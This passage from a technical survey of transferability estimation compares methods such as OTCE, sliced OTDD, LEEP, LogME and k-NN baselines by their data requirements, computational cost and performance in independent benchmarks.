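| Clipart | 31.1 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Painting | 26.7 | 94.4 | 93.3 |
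| Line drawing | 5.6 | 2.2 | 97.8 |
| Real photograph | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Sketch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 52.2 | 67.5 | 86.4 |

OTCE's whole advantage over NCE comes from line drawings, although Tan and colleagues report the averages as a clear win for OTCE. On the other four styles, NCE averages 83.9% and OTCE 83.6%. The many scores near 0 or 100 suggest that one source was best for nearly all the tasks in a style, so the test amounts to about five decisions instead of hundreds. For line drawings, the measured transfers used to set OTCE's weights may have revealed which source was best. Trying each source on the same auxiliary tasks and keeping the most accurate might have worked as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

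### Versions without auxiliary tasks

Dropping the domain difference removes the need for weights and lowers the correlations in the table by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Transferability Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Task* (2021) made the same simplification to extend the method to labelling every pixel of an image. It treats pixels as the points to transport and, according to Ding and colleagues, uses only a sample of them to keep the problem small.

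*Practical Transferability Estimation for Image Classification Tasks* (Tan, Li and Huang, 2021) made the next improvement by adding OTDD's idea of a label distance. Its coupling cost gives equal weight to the distance between the features and the distance between the labels' distributions. The score, called JC-NCE, is the conditional entropy of the resulting label table. Matching whole classes to each other makes the coupling less likely to link a dog to a lion just because two photographs look alike. On the same tasks, this raised the correlation from 0.906 to 0.914 when the number of categories varied, and from 0.542 to 0.615 when it was fixed. The 0.615 is higher than the original OTCE's correlation, and JC-NCE uses no measured transfers.

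A harder test of choosing between networks used 15 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods and transferred them to seven datasets. JC-NCE's average correlation with accuracy was 0.894 with a new head and 0.833 after fine-tuning, below the older H-score's 0.928 and 0.848. JC-NCE ranked the best network first for three of the seven datasets with a new head and for one after fine-tuning.

They attribute the H-score's success to the similarity of the source and target images, and call JC-NCE more robust overall because the H-score had correlated negatively with accuracy on DomainNet and Office31. That argument depends on a confusion of signs. The JC-NCE paper reports an average correlation for the H-score of −0.73 when the number of classes varies and 0.37 when it is fixed. The OTCE paper reports the same correlations with the signs reversed, and concludes that the H-score fails when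 the number is fixed. The JC-NCE paper's signs look right, because a target with more classes allows a higher H-score but is harder to classify accurately. If so, the H-score works moderately well in the harder setting, where the number of classes is fixed, though still worse than the transport-based scores, and its apparent failure there comes from a reversed sign.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability-Guided Cross-Domain Cross-Task Transfer Learning*, presented the two simplified scores again as F-OTCE (the conditional entropy of a coupling based on features) and JC-OTCE (the same, but the coupling also uses label distances). A small constructed example shows why label distances can help. One source network reaches an accuracy of 0.78 on the target and another reaches 0.99. F-OTCE scores them −0.47 and −0.50, which ranks the worse network higher, while JC-OTCE scores them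 −0.17 and −0.10, which ranks them correctly.

On 1,000 images, F-OTCE took 9.3 seconds for a pair of tasks, including the time to compute the features, and JC-OTCE took 10.8. The original OTCE needed another 43 minutes to retrain the source network on three auxiliary tasks. The average Spearman correlations in DomainNet tests with a new head were:

| Target tasks | OTCE | JC-OTCE | F-OTCE | LEEP | NCE |
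|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images per category | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.875 | 0.815 | 0.775 |
| 50 categories each | 0.555 | 0.587 | 0.534 | 0.503 | 0.517 |

The paper reports that JC-OTCE improves correlation by an average of 25.8% over earlier scores that need no auxiliary tasks. Much of that gain probably comes from the negative correlations it reports for H-score and LogME with 50 categories per task. In that setting, JC-OTCE's correlation is only 0.08 higher than LEEP's, and on Office31 the difference is 0.01. F-OTCE and JC-OTCE therefore improve on LEEP mainly when the target has few images per class and differs in style from the source.

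F-OTCE can also be used as a training objective, because each step of the Sinkhorn algorithm is differentiable. Tan and colleagues first trained the source network for one pass through the data to raise its F-OTCE score for the target, then fine-tuned it as usual. In tests with few labelled images, this improved accuracy by up to 4.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Sliced OTDD: sorting in place of transport

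Transport is easy when all the points lie on a line, because it only requires sorting both sets and matching their points in order. Sliced transport projects the data onto many random directions, solves this problem along each one, and averages the results. This doesn't work directly for OTDD, because each point includes a label that is itself a distribution.

Khai Nguyen and colleagues turn the label into a number as well. For a random direction θ, they project all the inputs of a class and compute a scaled moment of the result:

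M_λ(class) = average of (θ·x)^λ / λ! over the inputs x of the class

With λ = 1 this is the mean of the projected class, and larger values of λ capture its spread and shape. The point (x, y) then becomes the single number

ψ₀(θ·x) + ψ₁M_λ₁(y) + … + ψ₅M_λ₅(y)

where the weights ψ and the orders λ are also random. The sliced distance, s-OTDD, is the average transport cost between the two sets of numbers over many such draws.

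Suppose we compare the four classes from the OTDD example using a single moment and weights of 0.8 and 0.6. For λ = 1, the source points become 0 and 5.6 and the target points become 1.4 and 7. Both matched pairs differ by 1.4, so the squared cost is 1.96. For λ = 2, the source points become 0.3 and 8.3, the target points become 1.4 and 12.7, and the average squared cost rises to 10.3. Most of the increase comes from squaring the inputs, which widens the gap between 4 and 5. The rest comes from the larger spread of the last class.

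The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of draws. But the estimate converges to s-OTDD, which is a different distance from OTDD. Khai Nguyen and colleagues prove that s-OTDD is also a valid metric under some conditions on the moments. Experiments are needed to test whether it orders datasets as OTDD does.

The running time of s-OTDD grows as L(n log n + dn) and doesn't depend on the number of classes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, s-OTDD handled the full datasets, while the exact and Gaussian versions of OTDD and two other fast approximations ran out of memory before reaching 30,000 images. On the text datasets, s-OTDD took about a tenth as long as exact OTDD.

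To check how well s-OTDD agrees with OTDD, the team computed both distances between pairs of random subsets of MNIST, and of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 to 10,000 images each. With 10,000 draws, s-OTDD correlated significantly with exact OTDD, about as well as the Gaussian shortcut did. The test is limited because random subsets of one dataset differ only in size and by chance, so the agreement may come largely from both distances falling as the samples grow.

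The team then repeated the transfer experiments from the OTDD paper. For the digit datasets, they measured the accuracy gap between a network trained on the full target dataset and the transferred network. A good distance should therefore correlate positively with this gap.

| Test | Exact OTDD | s-OTDD |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, letter and clothing collections (Spearman) | about 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Text collections (Pearson) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
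| Altered Tiny-ImageNet to CIFAR-10, with accuracy (Spearman) | −0.70 | −0.74 |

The sliced distance therefore predicts transfer almost as well as the exact distance, which did slightly better on text by Spearman correlation. Both distances correlated only modestly with transfer on the digit collections, where Alvarez-Melis and Fusi had found a correlation of −0.59 using a different measure of success. The five collections in their test give at most 20 ordered pairs, so a correlation of 0.40 could easily be chance. Wasserstein task embedding, a rival approximation that first turns the labels into vectors, had a correlation of 0.37.

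For the altered versions of Tiny-ImageNet, s-OTDD took about 53,000 seconds (nearly 15 hours) with 50,000 images per dataset, while exact OTDD took about 74,000 seconds with 5,000 images. The speedup was smaller than the tenfold one on text, partly because s-OTDD used 100,000 draws here.

Khai Nguyen and colleagues also split Tiny-ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes, enlarged the images to 224 × 224 pixels, and retrained the last layer of an 18-layer network for each transfer. The sliced distance, computed with 5,000 sampled pairs of images and 500,000 draws, correlated strongly with the gain in accuracy. They had no OTDD result for comparison because OTDD could not run on images of that size.

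## What each method needs and what it costs

An engineer has to know which estimators can run before asking which predicts best. The table lists what the main methods need in their original forms. A directional score can differ between transfer from task A to task B and transfer from B to A, while a symmetric score is the same for both.

| | Taskonomy | RSA | Conditional entropy | LEEP | H-score, LogME | OTDD | OTCE |
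|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source labels | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with its head | Yes | No | Yes |
| Target labels | Yes | Yes, to train the target model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained target model | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shared inputs | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
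| Kind of task | Any | Any | Classification for both | Classification for both | Any source; classification target, or regression with LogME | Classification for both | Classification for both |
| Direction | Directional | Symmetric | Directional | Directional | Directional | Symmetric | Directional |
| Dominant cost | One training run per source | Training the target model | Counting labels | Running target images through each source | Running target images through each source | Transport between the datasets | Running both datasets through each source, and three retraining runs to set the weights |

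The need for source data often determines which method can be used, because many public networks are released as weights without their training data. OTDD and OTCE can't run without that data. Ding and colleagues call methods that need the source data source-dependent and the rest source-free. They add that published comparisons mix the two, which may be unfair to the source-free methods.

*Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) has a similar table for 23 methods, but it lists LEEP as needing source data and OTCE as not needing it, the reverse of what is in the papers that introduced them. Someone who had only a network's weights and relied on that table would wrongly rule out LEEP and try OTCE, which they couldn't compute. Both surveys also group RSA with the methods that use source data, although RSA needs only one set of images, which can come from the target.

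As the source model row shows, conditional entropy and OTDD need no trained network, so they can help an engineer decide which dataset to label or train on. The other methods rate networks that already exist. But conditional entropy requires the two tasks to share inputs. NCE avoids this by using the source model's predictions, so it has the same needs as LEEP.

### Counting operations for 20 sources

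Suppose a target task has 5,000 labelled photographs in ten classes, and there are 20 candidate source networks, each with 2,048 features and 1,000 output classes. Assume one forward pass, which runs one photograph through a network, takes 4 × 10⁹ operations. Fine-tuning makes 30 passes through the photographs and takes three times as many operations per photograph, because it also computes how to change each weight. The optimal-transport method uses a sample of 5,000 images from each source dataset and runs the Sinkhorn algorithm for 1,000 rounds.

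| Step | Operations per source | All 20 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Counting pairs of labels | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁵ |
| LEEP's sums | 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| H-score's matrices | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Fitting a linear head to stored features | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| LogME's matrices | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Transport between features | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Forward passes over the target photographs | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
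| Fine-tuning once | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Fine-tuning with 20 combinations of settings | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The H-score needs a covariance matrix, which takes 5,000 × 2,048² = 2.1 × 10¹⁰ operations, and its inverse, which takes roughly 2,048³ = 8.6 × 10⁹. LogME decomposes a matrix of the same size, counted here as taking ten times as many operations as the inverse. Transport needs 5,000 × 5,000 × 2,048 = 5 × 10¹⁰ operations for the distances and about as many again for the Sinkhorn rounds.

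LEEP, the H-score and LogME all need the forward passes, and the remaining arithmetic adds at most 0.5% to the total, so speed is no reason to prefer one of them. Once the features and outputs are stored, an engineer can compute all three with little extra computation.

Published running times show the same pattern. Tan and colleagues timed the scores on 1,000 target images with a CPU, including the forward passes. NCE took 8.92 seconds, LEEP 8.97, the H-score 9.02 and LogME 9.23, while retraining the source network took 858 seconds on a GPU. *LEAD*, which predicts how a network's outputs will change during fine-tuning, reports that extracting the features of CIFAR-10 took 420 seconds. Computing its score took another 45 seconds, compared with 26 for GBC and 92 for methods that simulate fine-tuning in the feature space. Including feature extraction, the slowest method took only about 15%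 longer than the fastest.

Without the retraining runs that set its weights, OTCE would take about twice as much computation as LEEP here, because each network must also process its 5,000 source images. The retraining can take far more. If the three runs are fine-tuning runs on 5,000 photographs each, they add 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per source, three times as many as fine-tuning that source once on the target. In that case the original score saves computation only if the same weights are reused for many targets. F-OTCE and JC-OTCE avoid the retraining. According to *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* (2021), which introduced GBC, the computation for transport grows with the square of the number of images, making it infeasible for datasets as large as ImageNet. With a target of fixed size, though, it grows only in proportion to the source. Each extra source image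 adds about 2 × 10⁷ operations for transport and 4 × 10⁹ for its forward pass. Memory is the tighter limit. Matching ImageNet's 1.28 million training images to 5,000 target images requires a table of 6.4 billion entries, or about 26 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sampling the source images avoids this.

OTDD can compare raw pixels without any forward passes. For 224 × 224-pixel photographs and 20 sources, computing the distances between images alone would take about 7.5 × 10¹³ operations, a fifth as many as the forward passes. If OTDD instead uses features from one shared network, that network must process all 21 datasets, and the saving disappears. Exact transport can also be much slower than expected from these counts. It took more than 20 hours in an experiment by Khai Nguyen and colleagues on altered copies of Tiny-ImageNet.

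RSA needs a trained target network. If training it from scratch takes 100 passes through the photographs, it uses 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is 15 times as many as the forward passes for all 20 sources, but a sixth as many as fine-tuning each source once. A small or partly trained target network reduces this. Taskonomy's transfers averaged 16 GPU-hours, so 20 sources would take 320.

### When trying every source is affordable

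On a GPU that sustains 10¹³ operations a second, the forward passes in this example would take 40 seconds. Fine-tuning every source once would take an hour, and doing so with 20 combinations of settings would take 20 hours. Many engineers could accept 20 hours for a single target. An estimator is more worthwhile with larger networks, more images or many targets.

In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy such a search uses. For a target with 4,708 training X-rays, they fine-tuned 12 source networks, each with 18 layers, running 50 trials of learning rate and weight decay for each network. The search used 2.61 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a two-kilowatt heater for about 80 minutes. For a target with 97,477 eye scans, it used 65.68 kilowatt-hours.

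Training only a new head on every source is practical whenever LEEP or LogME is, because it uses the same forward passes, and fitting a linear head by least squares takes about as many operations as the H-score. Repeating the fit for 20 weight-penalty strengths takes at most 1.2 × 10¹³ operations in total, or 3% as many as the forward passes. *Is H&E Image-to-Spatial Transcriptomics Simpler Than It Looks?* (2026) reports times for a similar fit that predicts gene activity from tissue images. With 512 features from a frozen network and 500 outputs, the fit took 0.45 seconds for 10,000 locations and 1.26 seconds for 50,000. Four times as many features would mean about 16 times as much matrix work, so a fit in the example above would probably take a few seconds per source.

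The accuracy of these heads on held-out images measures transfer directly if the engineer plans to use frozen features, so there is little reason to estimate it another way. If the engineer plans to fine-tune, that accuracy is another estimate of transfer.

Heads need more computation if training crops or flips the photographs differently on each pass through the data, because stored features can't be reused and every new version needs its own forward pass. Thirty passes through the data would then take 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, a third as many as fine-tuning. Targets such as depth maps also need a larger decoder than a linear head.

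Testing combinations of sources also takes a lot of computation. Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026), in *RADAR*, consider adding several source datasets to the target's training data. Each extra candidate doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 candidates give more than a million. At 3 × 10¹⁰ operations per head, testing them all would take at least 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, about as many as fine-tuning all 20 source networks once. In their experiments, they add one source at a time and measure the true gain by training a small two-layer head on frozen features, with ten random seeds. The estimators they test use the same features, so in this setting an estimator saves little computation unless there are many combinations to compare.

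### When something is missing

| What is missing | Methods that can't run | Methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Source data and labels | OTDD, OTCE, Task2Vec, conditional entropy in its original form | Taskonomy, RSA, LEEP, H-score, LogME |
| Target labels | Every method in the first table | RankMe, CLID, transport between the inputs alone |
| Target classes, because the target is a number | Conditional entropy, LEEP, H-score, OTDD, OTCE | Taskonomy, RSA, LogME, Linear MSE |
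| A trained target model | RSA | All the others, with PARC as the closest substitute for RSA |

Which methods can be used also depends on what the owner of the source network releases. A service that returns only class probabilities allows LEEP but not the H-score or LogME, and one that returns only features allows the H-score and LogME but not LEEP. Transport distances may still be possible to compute if the data's owner cooperates. Most of the computation in s-OTDD goes into projecting each dataset and sorting the results, which can be done separately for each dataset. Khai Nguyen and colleagues suggest using it for datasets stored on different machines. A hospital could run this step on its own images and share only the sorted numbers, provided both sides used the same random projections. This would not guarantee privacy, because enough projections determine the distribution of the data.

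**Target labels.** Ding and colleagues describe two scores that can rate a network when the target has no labels. RankMe uses the rank of the feature table, the number of independent directions in which the features vary. CLID measures how easily a nearest-neighbour classifier can learn the clusters that the features form. Neither score depends on the task, so each would recommend the same source for "bald" as for "smiling" on the same face photographs. Transport between the inputs alone has the same limitation. RSA can compare two networks on unlabelled images, but training the target network requires labels.

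Most of the other methods can be used once a small sample is labelled, but some need more than a few images per class. *LEAD* reports that PED, an estimator that simulates fine-tuning, could not rank the networks with two or five images per class, because its simulation separated the classes perfectly for every network and so gave them all the same score. Claßen and colleagues saw SFDA fail in the same way on some medical targets. N-LEEP also failed on some of these targets, because its mixture of normal distributions could not be fitted with the standard settings.

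For regression targets, LogME works unchanged, and Linear MSE amounts to trying every source with frozen features. The H-score can be used if the engineer divides the target values into ranges, as Bao and colleagues did with image outputs. But it then ignores the order of the values, treating neighbouring ranges as no more alike than distant ones.

**Target model.** PARC can replace RSA when there is no target network. It also works for numerical targets, because the labels only have to form lists of numbers that it can compare.

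### What a symmetric score can't express

RSA and OTDD give the same score whichever task is the source. According to *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability*, early work on how tasks are related also used symmetric measures, based on the idea that related tasks could be learned together more efficiently. A symmetric score suits joint training, where neither task is the source.

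A symmetric score can't help decide which of two tasks to train first. Suppose a collection of dog photographs covers 100 equally common breeds, 20 of which are terriers. One task is to name the breed, and the other is to say whether the dog is a terrier. The breed determines whether the dog is a terrier, so the conditional entropy of the terrier label given the breed is 0. The terrier label still leaves 20 possible breeds if the dog is a terrier and 80 if it isn't, so on average 4.11 of the original 4.61 nats of uncertainty about the breed remain. Mutual information, a symmetric score, is 0.50 nats whichever task comes first.

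The direction of transfer matters when there is only enough money to label one task in full. In Taskonomy, for example, surface normals were a better source for depth than depth was for normals, but a symmetric score would be the same for both directions.

A directional score is not always enough to make this choice, because the two directions have different targets. "Terrier" has only 0.50 nats of entropy, so its conditional entropy would be low with any source. Dividing by the target's entropy corrects for this. The breed removes 100% of the uncertainty about "terrier", while "terrier" removes 11% of the uncertainty about the breed. Raw LEEP and LogME scores are just as hard to compare across targets, and they require a trained network for each direction. Conditional entropy can guide the choice before any training if the tasks share inputs. So can Task2Vec's asymmetric distance, which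 needs only a general probe network and labelled data for both tasks.

Symmetry does no harm when ranking sources for a single target. All 20 scores in the earlier example concern the same target, so a symmetric score can put the 20 sources in any order. Symmetry was not why Task2Vec's symmetric distance led to poor choices of source, because the correction that improved it depends only on the source. Symmetry restricts the rankings only when the same tasks serve as both sources and targets, as in Taskonomy.

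## How the predictions have held up in independent tests

Most of the results so far come from the people who proposed the method being tested, and these results often contradict one another. As Agostinelli and colleagues point out, NCE and LogME both beat LEEP in the paper that introduced LogME. But LEEP beat NCE in the papers that introduced LEEP and OTCE, and beat LogME in the paper that introduced GBC.

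Outside tests could settle these disagreements, but most cover only source-free scores such as LEEP, H-score and LogME, and few cover Taskonomy, RSA or OTDD. Some testers also have a stake in the outcome. Agostinelli's team, for example, had introduced GBC, and other groups tested existing estimators partly to show that a new one was better.

### 715,000 experiments with different winners

Agostinelli and colleagues defined an experiment by its pool of sources, its target and its measure of agreement, and varied each separately. For semantic segmentation, they trained the same network design on each of 17 datasets, including street, indoor, aerial and underwater images. They then fine-tuned each network on the other 16 datasets, mostly with 150 images. For each target, they used all 4,368 possible pools of 11 of the 16 sources. They judged five estimators on each pool by Pearson, Kendall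 and weighted Kendall correlation and by relative top-1 accuracy, which gave 17 × 4,368 × 4 = 297,024 experiments.

The image classification experiments used 19 ImageNet networks of different designs, each fine-tuned on nine targets. Testing every possible pool of 14 networks added 418,608 experiments. The table gives the share of experiments in which each estimator came first.

| Estimator | Choosing a source dataset (segmentation) | Choosing a network design (classification) |
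|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% |
| N-LEEP | 4% | 73% |

N-LEEP was the worst of the five estimators in one setting and by far the best in the other. Within a setting, the ranking of the estimators depended most on the target. Agostinelli and colleagues compared pairs of experiments that differed only in the target, and computed the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. In segmentation it averaged 0.23, which means that the rankings for two targets agreed on about six of the ten pairs of estimators, compared with five expected by chance. The average was 0.53 when only the measure changed and 0.60 when only the pool changed. The classification rankings were more stable, with averages of 0.62, 0.69 and 0.80 for changes of target, measure and pool respectively.

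A paper could easily have reached the opposite conclusion by choosing a different target dataset or correlation measure. H-score did better than LogME on ADE20K, a set of varied everyday scenes, but worse on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. On COCO, another set of everyday photographs, N-LEEP did better than H-score by weighted Kendall correlation but worse by Pearson correlation.

The 715,632 experiments are far from independent, because they all reuse the same 443 transfers (17 × 16 for segmentation and 19 × 9 for classification). Any two pools of 11 drawn from the same 16 sources share at least six. The real sample is 17 targets for segmentation and nine for classification. The win rates also don't measure how well the winning estimator predicts, and the best of five may still predict poorly.

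There is little sign that the team favoured its own method, GBC, which won neither comparison. GBC did come first in their test of ordering target tasks with equal numbers of classes, but it scored only 0.54 to N-LEEP's 0.53.

Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran about 164,000 fine-tuning trials, likewise concluded that unequal classes in earlier work had made NCE and LEEP look better than they are. In *Benchmarking Transferability*, Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) also found that estimators' performance varied across scenarios. They report that their own proposed estimator improved results by 3.5% when only the head is trained.

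### A fixed order that ignores the target

Many papers that introduce an estimator test it in much the same way, on 11 networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on well-known image datasets. In October 2025, Singh and colleagues showed that a single ranking of the networks, chosen in advance and used for every target, does better on this test than any of the six estimators they tried.

ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 are at the top of the list. They belong to two families of networks that come in several sizes, and the number in each name is the number of layers. The two families then alternate, each with its next smaller size, down to ResNet-34 in seventh place. GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 come next, and MobileNet and MNASNet are last.

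The table gives weighted Kendall correlations for the list and for the three best estimators.

| Target | Fixed order | LogME | N-LEEP | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Textures | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
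| Average | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Only H-score on CIFAR-10 ties with the fixed order. LogME's lowest correlation in its own paper was about 0.5, but here it falls below that on three of the six targets.

The fixed order does well because the pool contains the same designs in several sizes, and the larger version nearly always transfers better. Singh and colleagues found that ResNet-152 was the best network on 8 of the 10 datasets. The runner-up was always ResNet-152, DenseNet-201 or ResNet-101. MobileNet and MNASNet, both designed for phones, were consistently at the bottom.

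Weighted Kendall magnifies the effect. In a pool of 11, the pairs that include the best network carry 40% of the total weight. An estimator that ranked ResNet-152 first and the other ten at random would therefore score about 0.40 on average wherever ResNet-152 is best.

The 0.91 may be slightly too high, because the order combines size with an alternation between two families, and that choice is easier to make after seeing how the networks did. A fairer test would set the order using other targets. But 0.91 is still far above 0.57, and always choosing the biggest network would have been right most of the time.

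Singh and colleagues then removed ResNet-152, ResNet-101, DenseNet-201 and DenseNet-169 one after another, leaving seven networks. The second column of the next table shows the results for these seven, averaged over the six targets.

| Estimator | All 11 networks | Seven networks |
|---|---|---|
| N-LEEP | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| SFDA | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GBC | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LogME | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| H-score | 0.55 | 0.13 |
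| TransRate | 0.20 | −0.06 |

LogME and H-score lost most of their predictive power. GBC improved, but it had started with essentially none. Even N-LEEP, the best on the smaller pool, had correlations ranging from −0.28 on aircraft to 0.81 on textures. Correlations over seven networks are noisy, so the order of the estimators in the second column means little, but none of them predicted reliably.

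The team then built a harder test from six networks of similar size, none of which is an improved version of another, and 15 datasets that include insects, satellite images, fungi and human cells. The best network varied by dataset. A fixed order of the networks now averaged only 0.31, ranging from −0.30 to 0.77, but the estimators did worse. GBC had the highest average of the estimators, 0.17, and beat the fixed order on four of the 15 datasets. SFDA averaged 0.15, TransRate 0.13, and LogME and H-score 0.06 each.

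For a random ordering of six networks, the plain Kendall correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.35 around zero, which falls to about 0.09 when averaged over 15 datasets. Weighted Kendall varies somewhat more, so GBC's 0.17 is less than two standard deviations above what guessing would give. The fixed order had an advantage because the team derived it from the networks' results on the same 15 datasets.

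The same problem occurs outside this pool. Singh and colleagues cite an object detection test in which one version of a detector won 4 of 5 tasks, and a test of image models in which the larger of two sizes won 8 of 11.

### Why a gap in scores is not a gap in accuracy

Rank correlation doesn't measure whether the gaps between scores match the gaps in accuracy. In the five-source example from the first section, scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 rank the sources perfectly. But the first and second sources are two points apart in accuracy, while the second and third are eight points apart, and the score gap is the same for both pairs. This matters to an engineer if the network with the highest score is twice as slow as the runner-up, because a good rank correlation doesn't show whether the difference in scores reflects enough extra accuracy to justify the slower network.

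Singh and colleagues took the networks two at a time and correlated the difference in score with the difference in accuracy. Averaged over the six targets, the correlation was 0.43 for SFDA, 0.30 for N-LEEP, 0.10 for H-score and 0.05 for LogME, and it was negative for GBC and TransRate. This measure differs from the ordinary Pearson correlation between scores and accuracies only if each pair is counted once, because counting every pair in both directions gives the same value. On the pet photographs, a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 2.5 points or 0.5 points.

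LogME's scale also changes with the target. On the aircraft photographs, the 11 scores lie between about 0.92 and 0.93, while accuracies run from roughly 68% to 85%. On CIFAR-10, the scores range from about 0.3 to 0.5, while accuracies differ by only about four points. A score gap of 0.01 is nearly the whole range for the aircraft photographs but negligible for CIFAR-10, so a rule such as "ignore differences below 0.05" can't be applied to every target.

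### Nearest neighbours as a baseline

A simple baseline can also take the target task into account. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (k-NN stands for k nearest neighbours) splits the target's training images into 80% and 20% and computes the source network's features for all of them. It then classifies each image in the smaller part using the labels of the 200 images in the larger part with the most similar features. The score is the share of images classified correctly. The method requires no training, and the result hardly depended on the number of neighbours.

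The study compared this baseline with 23 existing scores in more than 42,000 experiments, varying what changes between source and target:

- **Domain and task.** Four source datasets (ImageNet, species, places and birds) and 12 targets, from dog breeds to eye scans.
- **Domain only.** The domain is the kind of image. The targets were the six styles of DomainNet, which share the same categories. The source was ImageNet or one of the other styles.
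- **Task only.** Versions of three datasets with some of the classes removed.
- **Network design only.** Eleven ImageNet networks of different designs, each transferred to the 12 targets.

In the first three settings, the source is fixed and the estimator ranks targets. Only the last setting tests how well the estimator chooses among networks for a given target.

The study also asked whether the scores predict gain, defined as

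gain = (accuracy with the source − accuracy from random weights) / (accuracy with the source)

so a network that reaches 90% with pretraining and 60% without it has a gain of 0.33. The table gives average weighted Kendall correlations, first with accuracy and then with gain. The figures for network design are averages over the 12 targets.

| Score | Domain and task | Domain only | Task only | Design only |
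|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
| GBC | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.49 / 0.01 |
| N-LEEP | 0.50 / 0.41 | 0.40 / −0.14 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.61 / −0.12 |
| LEEP | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.26 / −0.26 |
| NCE | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.41 / 0.23 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.45 / −0.47 |
| OTCE | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.27 / −0.46 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.10 / −0.51 |
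| LogME | −0.47 / −0.13 | 0.63 / 0.44 | −0.24 / −0.32 | 0.37 / 0.11 |
| H-score | −0.43 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.31 | −0.71 / −0.01 | 0.10 / 0.45 |

Nearest neighbours had the best or nearly the best figure in every column and was the only score that stayed clearly above zero in all of them. LogME and H-score were close to the top when only the domain changed, but they correlated negatively with accuracy whenever the number of classes varied. Agostinelli and colleagues found the same weakness in LogME. GBC predicted accuracy best in the first column but was mediocre in the second.

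The case for the nearest-neighbour baseline is weaker for an engineer choosing among networks than the whole table suggests. The baseline and N-LEEP predict accuracy about equally well, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.61. The baseline's correlation also falls to 0.31 on aerial photographs and 0.34 on pets, where N-LEEP reaches 0.94. The baseline's advantages are that it is simple and rarely fails badly.

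Part of its lead in predicting gain may come from the formula. To predict gain from a score, the study applies the same kind of formula to the scores of the pretrained network and a random one. That works for positive scores such as k-NN accuracy, but LEEP and NCE are zero or negative. In the example with wolves and lions, the useful source had a LEEP score of −0.34, and a source that learned nothing would have −0.69. The formula gives (−0.34 + 0.69)/(−0.34) = −1.03, which predicts a loss even though the useful source is clearly better. If the study used the formula unchanged, the negative figures for LEEP, NCE and OTCE in the last column may be due more to the formula than to the estimators.

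The study recommends its own baseline, k-NN, so that result needs outside confirmation. Bolya and colleagues provide some, since they found that nearest-neighbour accuracy beat their own PARC score before they adjusted either one.

### Medical images and moving reference rankings

A good estimator of transfer would be especially useful in medical imaging, where labels are scarce and training on ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects may transfer poorly to images in which disease shows as a slight change of texture.

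Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks*, tested seven scores on skin lesions, breast tissue and brain tumours. They fine-tuned ten ImageNet networks on each task with 75 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, 2,250 training runs in all. They measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. On brain tumours, the Kendall correlations were:

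| Score | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| LogME | 0.58 |
| N-LEEP | 0.49 |
| H-score with shrinkage | 0.41 |
| H-score | 0.27 |
| GBC | 0.14 |
| LEEP | 0.09 |
| NCE | −0.18 |

Ranking ten networks at random gives a correlation with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so only LogME's correlation is clearly beyond chance. LogME was also among the best scores on breast tissue, but its correlation on skin lesions was negative. Chaves and colleagues advise medical practitioners not to rely on any of the seven scores yet.

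They suspected that the small number of classes might be the cause, and tested this by merging the 37 breeds in the pet photographs into two classes, cats and dogs. Every correlation fell but stayed high, so having two classes is not enough to explain the medical results.

In a second experiment, NCE and LEEP did very well at predicting whether fine-tuned networks would keep working on skin or breast images from a different collection. This probably doesn't show that they predict transfer, because Chaves and colleagues computed the scores using the labels of the new images and the fine-tuned network, whose head already predicts the medical classes. NCE then measures how well the network's predictions match the correct labels, which is close to measuring accuracy.

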